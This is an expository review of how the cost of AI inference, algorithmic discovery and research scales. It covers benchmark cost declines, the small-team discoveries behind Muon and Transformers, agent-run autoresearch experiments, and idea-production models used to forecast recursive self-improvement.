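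The algorithmic part is close to the threefold yearly fall in training compute from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, but it measures savings in running models rather than in training them. As in the example of the model with a third of the parameters, a threefold saving for users can accompany a ninefold fall in training compute or no fall at all. Better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs all count as algorithmic progress here, and each affects training costs differently.

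### A 13-fold decline, and why it slows

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13x a year. They used five benchmarks and looked for the cheapest way to reach each score, taking into account the number of tokens used. The cost fell 7x to 10x a year for game puzzles and 16x to 19x for mathematics, according to a summary in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

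The summary's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 could reach it in early 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004, about 725 times less. (The scale starts from the score that guessing would produce, so 75% means 81.25% of answers correct, as the Portuguese article Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains.)

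Part of that saving must come from using fewer tokens. At Luna's launch price, $0.0004 pays for at most 67 output tokens, even if the input is free. If the later price cut was as large as tenfold, the same amount still pays for fewer than 700. Luna therefore reached the score with little or no written reasoning. Newer models tend to use more tokens to get their best results, but they can need far fewer to match an older model's score.

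The cost of a given score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, at 66% a quarter, or 75x a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7x a year. Roodman and Bye suggest, but haven't tested, that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors catch up. If they are right, the early rate includes a large fall in markups, and the later rate is a better guide to how fast the cost of running the models falls. The later rate happens to be almost the same as Gundlach and colleagues' rate for open-weight models.

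The cost of reaching some targets has not fallen smoothly. The cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). Developers may also have trained models specifically for the tests, which would make the models look cheaper for other work than they are. Few customers switch every time a cheaper suitable model appears.

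### A price index for the whole market

Zhu studied the whole range of text and code models on the market, as a statistical agency might study cars or computers. He combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores.

The simplest kind of index follows the price of each existing model from month to month. By that measure, prices fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. This method misses most of the improvement. If a company sells a model for $10 and then releases a much better one for $10, neither model's price has changed, but buyers get more for their money. Zhu therefore also built a *hedonic* index, which adjusts prices for quality by fitting

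log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect

and using the month effects to track what a given capability costs. On this index, prices fell about 40% a year, or 1.7x, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale actually rose by about 7% a year, so the whole decline came from newer models being more capable.

The measured fall in prices depends on how much better one model is than another, as well as on how the models rank. Zhu found six benchmarks that worked differently for models from different years, possibly because test questions had leaked into training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking, but in one version of the index it reduced the yearly fall in prices from 59% to 32%.

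| Estimate | Period | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2025 estimate | April 2023 to March 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | 9–900x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A benchmark run with best-value models | 5–10x |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | The cheapest way to reach a given score | 13x |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens at a given capability, across all models | 1.7x |

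The gap between 1.7x and 13x is hard to explain fully. Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, including those that few people use, which explains part of the gap. But when he looked at only the cheapest of the more capable models, prices still fell only 1.6x to 2.3x a year. An index of token prices also leaves out savings like Luna's, where a newer model needs fewer tokens for the same result.

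The measured rate of decline may depend heavily on the mix of models. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, prices fell about 7x a year, or 22x when Zhu gave more weight to the most-used models. The decline was also uneven. Two months in 2025 account for half of the index's total fall, and the index did not fall at all from January to July 2026, so buyers may not see a 13-fold saving every year.

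An index of the price per completed task could settle some of this, but Zhu could not tell whether that price had risen or fallen. Artificial Analysis had measured token use only once, in mid-2026, so he had to apply the same counts to earlier months. His data also included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, too few to test the 13x figure. In November 2026 he withdrew an earlier result on task prices because he lacked the evidence to support it.

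### The best available result

For buyers who always want the highest-scoring model, costs have gone up. Gundlach and colleagues find that running the best model of the day on their benchmarks became 3x to 18x more expensive each year. These rates are uncertain because only seven models set records on GPQA and five on each of the other two benchmarks. Zhu finds that the average list price per token rose only slightly over a similar period, so most of the increase in running costs probably comes from models using more tokens.

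On GPQA, higher spending seems to account for a good part of the progress. Among the best-value models, scores improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues controlled for price. The effect was smaller on the other benchmarks. On the mock AIME, a model costing $0.10 a run did about as well as one costing $1 a run had three months earlier.

A newer model can cost more to use even when its developer cuts prices. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it made a 75% cut to its charge for storing text that a model will reuse. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that the new model still cost $3.69 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, because its reasoning and answers cost more. Some companies are willing to pay such prices for a 10% to 20% performance advantage, according to Semafor's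 *Why companies are penny-pinching on tokens*.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, argues that using more and more computing to answer queries creates a lasting economic burden, because every use costs money, while a training run is paid for once. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may be temporary, since the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls so quickly. If that cost falls 5x a year, a task that costs $100 today would cost $4 in two years. The decline doesn't help a business that needs the best model now.

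Developers at the frontier can't wait for prices to fall either. Reinforcement learning takes huge numbers of attempts, and developers also have to test each new version. Gundlach and colleagues expect the cost of this work to rise along with the cost of running benchmarks. Developers pay their own computing costs rather than the list price, but research on the next model is likely to cost more if their newest model uses more computing to answer a question.

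## Case reports: discoveries made by small teams with little compute

Some of the main ideas in frontier models came from experiments that a few people ran on a handful of chips, though frontier developers' research costs may keep rising. People often cite four cases as evidence that important discoveries can be cheap.

| Discovery | Authors | Hardware | Time for one run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
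| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 | 2 gaming GPUs | 5 to 6 days | $1,000 to buy the cards |
| Transformer, 2017 | 8 | 8 Nvidia P100s | 3.5 days | $1,000 in rent |
| Muon, 2024 | 7 | 8 H100s | 25 minutes | $10 in rent |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | 1 | 4 H100s | About 3 days | $860 in rent |

The costs leave out salaries, data and failed attempts. Rental costs are based on $3 an hour for an H100 and $1.46 an hour for a P100, which was Google's public price at the time.

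### AlexNet and the Transformer

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which each program had five guesses to name the object in a photograph. It missed 15.3% of the photographs, while the best entries had missed 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, that improvement would have taken more than four years. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which sold for about $500 each. They split the network between the cards because it did not fit in one card's memory.

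The most expensive part was the data, which the Toronto team could use for free. Fei-Fei Li's group had spent years building ImageNet and had paid tens of thousands of online workers to label it. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had already trained similar networks on GPUs and won smaller contests in 2011. Going much further required bigger networks and many more chips. AlexNet itself is obsolete in 2026, but training large networks on GPUs is now the normal way to do AI research.

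The Transformer was first built for machine translation. Eight researchers, nearly all at Google, trained the largest version in 3.5 days on one machine with eight P100 chips, and it beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by a clear margin. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates that all the training runs in the Transformer paper took a total of 4 × 10^19 operations. That would take five and a half days at the machine's rated speed, or about 16 days at a third of that speed. Renting the machine for that long would cost $1,500 to $4,600.

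A university group could have afforded that. Salaries would have cost far more, since eight people on $350,000 a year cost $1.4 million for six months. The researchers could also draw on Google's software, colleagues and spare chips for experiments that never appeared in the paper. The design is still standard in 2026, but the first results showed only part of its value, because its advantage over older networks grows with compute. GPT-3 did much to reveal that value, and training it took nearly 8,000 times as many operations as all the runs in the original paper.

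### Muon

Muon came out of the nanoGPT speedrun in October 2024, when Keller Jordan used it to cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. It changes how training adjusts the large tables of numbers, or matrices, that make up most of a model. Each proposed adjustment is itself a matrix and can be written as

M = U S Vᵀ

where U and V describe a set of directions and the numbers in S, called singular values, give the size of the change in each direction. Usually a few directions dominate. Muon replaces M with something close to U Vᵀ, which makes the changes about equally large in every direction. An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon first scales M down and then applies a short formula five times. Each time, a singular value s becomes

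3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two. Further steps keep it near 1, which is accurate enough in practice.

It was unclear at first whether this would help large models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI scaled Muon up by adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and carefully adjusting the size of the updates. It then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. That takes about 10^23 operations by the usual rule. At the chip speed and rental price in DeepSeek-V3's accounts, the run would cost about $165,000, over 16,000 times as much as one speedrun attempt.

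Moonlight left open whether Muon was practical for the largest models. *Dion* (2025) estimated that, with the implementation available at the time, Muon would add around 24 seconds per step to a training run like that of Llama 3.1-405B, or roughly nine months over about a million steps. Developers evidently found ways around such problems. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon, and cites a finding that it needs half as much compute as AdamW, the previous standard.

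The saving may vary between training runs. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) finds that Muon usually makes fast progress early in training and slows down later, so a short test could overstate the saving. Moonshot also found that Muon did no better than AdamW when fine-tuning a model that someone else had trained.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees two or three examples of one coloured grid turning into another and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. People find the puzzles fairly easy. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a 7-million-parameter network that solved 44.6% of the first version and 7.8% of the harder second version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%, and DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% and 1.3%.

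The network keeps a current answer and a separate set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. It updates the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. The design simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier network with 27 million parameters that scored 40.3%. Its developers had trained it using only the last two of six internal steps, and justified the shortcut with a theorem whose conditions probably did not hold. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained through a whole cycle of steps. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, this one change raised accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%.

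The paper's most informative comparison was a Sudoku experiment in which each run took less than 36 hours on a single L40S, a mid-range data-centre GPU. If that GPU rents for about $1 an hour, each run cost under $40. An earlier analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI contest, had suggested that the repeated internal steps contributed little, so they were not an obvious subject for further research.

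The comparison with language models is less impressive than it sounds because the small network trains on ARC puzzles, with 1,000 altered copies of each, and can do nothing else. Grok 4 had already reached 66.7% on the first version of ARC, and newer general models are further ahead. Enlarging the network with extra layers or a mixture-of-experts design lowered accuracy, probably because there was too little data. A variant without attention was the best at Sudoku but solved none of the mazes.

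*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, gave the work first place among its paper awards. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites around a dozen related studies, so many researchers have taken up the idea. Unlike the other three discoveries, it has not yet mattered at scale, and there is no public sign that a frontier developer has built it into a general model.

### Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations

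Four famous cases cannot show how often discoveries take little compute. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, made a more systematic count in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and found the paper that introduced each one. He then added up the operations in all the experiments each paper reported, and separately recorded the combined speed of the chips.

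Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, mostly because they do the same calculation faster and can be tested in a few training steps. For the rest, compute per innovation grew 2.5x a year (95% interval: 1.9x to 3.4x). Barnett assumes that hardware price-performance improves 1.3x a year, which implies that the cost per innovation grew about 1.9x a year, more slowly than the cost of frontier training runs.

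He then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half, as would a cap on hardware equal to eight H100s. GPT-2's training took roughly 10^21 operations, which would cost about $2,000 today on H100s running at 40% of peak speed at $3 an hour, so about half of these innovations look affordable for almost any laboratory.

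This probably overstates what a small team could have done, because a small team faces both limits. Several of the innovations that needed few operations were methods for spreading a model across hundreds of chips, which nobody can test on eight. Only 10 to 14 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's list clearly fit within both limits, depending on the estimate used for GPT-2. He found no hardware figure for 13 innovations, and 12 of those used more operations than GPT-2.

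The discoveries that used little compute also tend to be older. All eight innovations from 2024 exceeded the GPT-2 cap, and seven of them used at least 6 × 10^22 operations. A method for predicting several tokens at once used the most, 3.85 × 10^23 operations, or about $800,000 of computing at the same price. That is about 10,000 times as much compute as the Transformer's experiments used.

Discoveries may have used more compute than they needed, however, because researchers at a large company have little reason to save chips when using them gives more convincing results. Barnett makes the same point, and thinks that a cap would push people towards experiments that need less compute and different kinds of ideas. In other ways the catalogue understates the compute needed, because it leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. It also ends in 2024 and covers only pre-training,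 so it includes neither Muon nor anything about reasoning models.

### What academic researchers have

Academic hardware is closer to Barnett's caps than to a frontier cluster. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that they typically had one to eight GPUs for a project, for days or at most weeks. With well-chosen settings, four GPUs could train Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, in 18 days. The original run used 64 GPUs for three days. The survey sample is small, and researchers who felt short of GPUs may have been more likely to respond.

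Academics may want to hire people more than they want more chips. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University surveyed over 400 AI researchers, and more of them would have spent extra money on hiring than on computing. Opinions may have changed since then, because the survey was done before ChatGPT came out.

An academic with eight GPUs for a few weeks could have run the Transformer experiments, Jordan's speedruns or the Tiny Recursive Model. But of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, 29 came from companies and only 7 from academia, though those 7 include important ones such as AdamW and FlashAttention.

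### Are there cheap discoveries left?

Small teams will probably make more such discoveries, because researchers have tried only a small fraction of the possible designs and a small test can cost less than a meal. Outsiders can also take risks that a large developer avoids. A student who tries an unusual method risks only a few days of work, while a company that uses one in a $500 million training run may lose the whole run. Epoch AI credits developers with less compute with some of these risky methods, including an attention design and a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek.

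In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a small project could find the missing insights for general AI and then overtake the rest of the world. One of his analogies was the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission on average, and grows exponentially if it causes slightly more. In the Chicago reactor, the average reached 1.0006. Yudkowsky argued that one modest improvement might similarly let an AI system start improving itself faster than people can improve it.

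The analogy supports the idea of a threshold better than that of a small team, because the reactor needed over 300 tonnes of graphite and Enrico Fermi's group had built a long series of smaller assemblies before it.

Paul Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about how progress usually happens. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that when many people want to build something, somebody normally builds a slightly worse version first. Competitors are also most likely to have already found the large gains that cost little. Big jumps are therefore most likely in neglected areas, and AI is no longer neglected.

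The four cases mostly fit Christiano's description. Each had a close predecessor. Cireșan's networks came before AlexNet, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model came before the Tiny Recursive Model. Translation systems already used attention before the Transformer, and the Shampoo optimizer used related mathematics before Muon.

Muon is the most awkward case for him. Researchers had spent a decade trying to beat Adam, the method behind AdamW, and better optimizers are valuable to every developer. Yet Jordan found a twofold saving with runs that cost about $10. If algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, a twofold gain equals a little under eight months of progress. That is large for one idea but far from decisive, and competitors were soon using it too.

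Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Google, which developed Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, had far more compute than most of the field. They could test whether an idea keeps working at larger scale, as Moonshot had to do for Muon. Epoch AI argues that even if the original discoveries did not need much compute, it is still significant that companies with so much of it made them.

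That is some evidence, but compute isn't the only explanation. Rich developers also pay better and hire many of the best people. Jordan, for example, joined OpenAI after his work on Muon. The eight researchers who invented the Transformer might still have done so if Google had given them only a single machine, but they might have had more trouble convincing anybody that it mattered.

Both sides also choose their examples after seeing which ideas succeeded. A fair price for a discovery has to include the attempts that failed:

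cost per discovery = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose each attempt takes $1,000 of computing and $25,000 of a researcher's time, and one in 2,000 produces something as useful as Muon. Each such discovery then costs, on average, $2 million in computing and $50 million in salaries. These figures are made up, and nobody knows the real success rate. On these numbers, the search would be worthwhile for the field, since halving the cost of one $500 million run saves $250 million, but no single team could count on a result.

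Selection can also exclude good ideas. A method that works on eight GPUs enters Barnett's catalogue only if a large developer notices it and pays for a larger test, so the catalogue may omit some cheap discoveries that were described in papers but never scaled up.

### Automated search on one GPU

AI agents can make many more attempts without using more of a researcher's time. In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the model predicts new text better. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that his agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. At five minutes each on an H100, that is 58 hours of computing, or about $175 plus the cost of running the agent. (Since 58 hours is more than two days, he presumably used more than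 one GPU or stopped some runs early.)

The agent worked on a model with 12 layers, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* records that its improvements carried over to one with 24, though that is a short step up in size. They cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a saving of 11%, or about $5 per run. Test scores vary between identical runs, but the average over five runs was comfortably above GPT-2's score. According to adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, one of the changes fixed an oversight by the people working on the code, who had never regularized some of the model's parameters to discourage it from fitting its training data too closely.

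Other improvements may not work on a larger model. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents worked on a similar task, a short training run of a small model on one H100. More than half of their total gain came from halving the amount of text the model processed before each update, which allowed about twice as many updates. But in February Karpathy had found that a larger, 26-layer nanochat model did better when this amount was doubled.

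Much of this work is tuning, which older software can also do. Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, methods that automatically search through model designs and settings. He replied that the older searches were far weaker than an agent that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on his task, with 24 hours of GPU time per method and three repetitions.

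| Method | Error in bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.991 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing code, small open model | 0.9814 |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a statistical method from 2011 | 0.9768 |
| Statistical method combined with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

TPE and the Opus agent effectively tied, since the difference between them was much smaller than the variation between repetitions. The combination did best. However, Ferreira and colleagues gave TPE a list of 14 settings to adjust, so it could not have found a fault elsewhere in the code. They also left out the cost of running the language models, and including it would favour TPE.

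A larger experiment suggests that agents are still better at combining existing ideas than at coming up with new ones. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks on a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. They made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 H200 hours, which would cost roughly $42,000 at $3 an hour. Their best result reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

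The agents built heavily on methods people had recently published, including several variants of Muon. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline. People also stepped in around 100 times, mostly to check on progress. backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* entry reports that coding agents on that separate benchmark mostly tuned settings and recovered only 9.3% of the progress people had made.

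These agents are already somewhat out of date, and Prime Intellect describes its experiment as a lower bound. Karpathy expects every frontier developer to use swarms of agents that tune small models and test the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales. Tuning the small models costs a few hundred dollars, so a student can copy that stage. Testing ten of the resulting ideas at the scale of Moonlight's training run would cost $1.65 million at that run's price.

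## Economic models of research cost and the forecasts built on them

An agent that tries 700 ideas in two days makes each attempt cheaper. It makes progress cheaper only if useful ideas do not become rarer just as fast. Economists describe this balance with an *idea production function*:

yearly growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research input and θ is a constant. For AI algorithms, A can be the inverse of the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance, so A doubles when that compute halves. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as technology advances.

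Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. Once A has quadrupled, the same number of researchers produces growth at half the old rate (4^(−0.5) = 0.5), so the field needs twice as many researchers to maintain the old rate. Two doublings of technology therefore require one doubling of research input. In general, a field that grows steadily gets λ/β doublings of technology for each doubling of input. This ratio is called the *return to research*.

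### Research productivity in chips and in AI

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They find that it has fallen sharply in every industry they examined. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* puts the fall in research productivity for chips at 6.8% a year. It also reports that yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have risen by 1.5% a year since 1960, but only with ever more research.

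Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so their figure also includes spending on equipment. The result depends on how they measure research effort. An early draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) put the increase for Moore's law at 75-fold, compared with 18-fold in the later version. The same draft estimates that research effort in the whole US economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 48-fold.

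Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the work, objects that constant exponential growth is an odd baseline. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the first and, unsurprisingly, took more people.

This objection matters because the chip industry's return to research was roughly five doublings of chip density for each doubling of research effort, even while its research productivity was falling. Growing at 6.8% a year, research effort takes about 42 years to rise 18-fold, which is about four doublings. Chip density doubles 21 times in that period.

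Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect the figures needed for the same test in AI. Staff at frontier developers grew 2x to 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3x a year. They settle on 3x a year for research input as a whole. For progress they use the threefold yearly gain in algorithms from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. The return is then

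ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

or one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of input. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, AI research productivity falls by two-thirds a year, because three times the input buys only the same growth rate. That probably exaggerates the decline. The staff figures include people who do no research, and better algorithms are not all that a research budget pays for.

The return also depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. It is 0.43 if algorithms improve 1.6x a year, the long-run rate estimated from re-runs of old tasks, and 2.1 if they improve 10x a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list for all stages of training.

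Other kinds of software have longer records than language models. The estimates for language models come from a 2025 essay by Ho and Whitfill, which Tadepalli includes in his comparison of published returns. Most of the other estimates come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

| Field | Central estimate of the return | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
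| Computer vision | Not given | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Not given | 0.46–3.67 |
| Satisfiability solvers | Not given | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Not given | 0.25–3.10 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the six ranges include 1. Chess has the best data, from the Stockfish program, but Erdil and colleagues consider even that evidence weak. They could not rule out that progress attracted effort, as well as effort producing progress. They also warn that dividing one growth rate by another probably greatly overstates the return in chess. Cunningham and colleagues use that shortcut for AI, so the true return there may be below 1.

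### Can researchers replace compute?

The formula has a single research input, but AI developers need both staff and compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing developer raises its compute per employee by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

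The difference becomes enormous if AI systems greatly increase the supply of research labour. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as much labour but no more chips, and the two inputs start out equally important:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35x |
| 1 | 10x |
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0 | None |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their basic equation relates compute per employee to the wage divided by the rental price of compute. It gives the σ of 2.58 in the table, which would mean that researchers and chips are easy to substitute for each other.

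They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. With that change, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same history can suggest that compute and research staff are substitutes or complements, depending on whether the input is raw compute or experiments. Suppose the price of compute halves while frontier models become ten times larger, and a company shifts its budget from staff to compute. An experiment at a tenth of frontier scale now costs five times as much. If raw compute is the input, the company bought so much more of it when the price fell that compute's share of the budget rose, as happens with substitutes.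 If experiments are the input, they took a larger share of the budget because they became more expensive and the company could not do without them, which is how complements behave.

Both estimates have serious problems. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that in 2024 OpenAI used over nine times as much compute for other research as for its final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

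The basic equation has better data but fails an important check. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of frontier training runs to the equation should barely change the estimate, but the estimate falls from 2.58 to −0.10. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every variation they tried, yet calculating compute prices another way lowers the basic estimate to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line.

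The dispute is still open, and more company data of the same kind may not settle it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories should randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Methods that work at small scale, such as Muon, make substitution easier because researchers can replace a large experiment with careful small ones. Substitution is harder when gains appear only in large models.

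### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems can do research, better algorithms increase research input because the same chips can do more research work. With a return above 1, each doubling of efficiency would lead to more than one further doubling, so progress could speed up without more people or chips, as long as neither became a bottleneck. If the return were below 1, each round of gains would be smaller than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same comparison as a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, which exceeds 1 when feedback is stronger than the growing difficulty of research. Progress can still be fast for other reasons when this number is below 1.

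Tadepalli thinks the standard formula treats quantity as a perfect substitute for quality, as if enough first-year students could do the work of one outstanding researcher. In his model, research consists of many tasks, some of which AI cannot yet do. Acceleration continues only if AI becomes efficient enough at the tasks it can do and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough.

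The human tasks limit how much even free and unlimited AI labour could achieve:

maximum research effort = human effort × (share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research effort can rise at most about sixfold. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. With no substitution between tasks, these limits would be twofold and tenfold.

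He estimates how fast AI is taking over tasks using METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Based on how METR's test tasks vary in length, he calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend that came from more training compute, he gets a return of 3.45, well above the 1 this condition requires.

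Efficiency is closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that it improves about 2.5x a year while staff grow about 2.4x, and that the return is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a runaway acceleration, because that figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. It is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

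His calculation leaves out the compute used for experiments. If research input grew 3x a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use for people and chips together, his efficiency return would fall to 0.84 at his central estimate of efficiency gains, which is too low to meet the test for acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid modelling individual tasks. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the product exceeds 1:

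return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The return is 1. The last factor is about 6.5, so a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 15 points. Each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%.

To test whether AI labour lowers the cost of research enough to sustain acceleration, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. Sustaining acceleration would have required research to become nearly 12 times as productive over those 16 points, so AI labour does not lower the cost enough.

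The reported 9% gain is a generous estimate. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. Faster engineering also speeds up only part of the research. But the threshold could be too high as well. If algorithms improve 7x a year and research input grows 3x, the required gain falls to 9%, which the reported gain would just meet. Several estimates of catch-up progress exceed 7x, although progress at the frontier may well be slower. The gain per point also seems to be increasing as models improve.

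Any acceleration could be short. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short accelerations, especially in work where an agent can quickly check whether a change helped. In a survey METR ran in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predictions, gave 8%.

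### If spending grows more slowly

Without a strong feedback loop, forecasts depend heavily on how long spending can keep growing. Three trends contribute to *effective compute*, the training compute that a model would have needed with today's methods:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × gain in price-performance × algorithmic progress

At recent rates this is 3.5 × 1.49 × 3, or 15.6x a year. If spending growth drops to 1.5x and the other two trends continue, it is 6.7x. Scores on the capabilities index rise roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so the speed of progress falls to

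ln 6.7 ÷ ln 15.6 = 69%

of what it was. An advance that would have taken four years takes almost six. Meanwhile, after three years the largest training run costs 3.4 times as much as at the start, instead of 43 times.

Algorithms may not keep improving at the same rate if compute growth slows, because developers discover and test better methods on the same chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic research. In its model, when compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows in proportion.

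| Yearly growth in spending | Algorithmic progress | Growth in effective compute | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5x | 3x | 15.6x | 100% |
| 1.5x | Continues at 3x | 6.7x | 69% |
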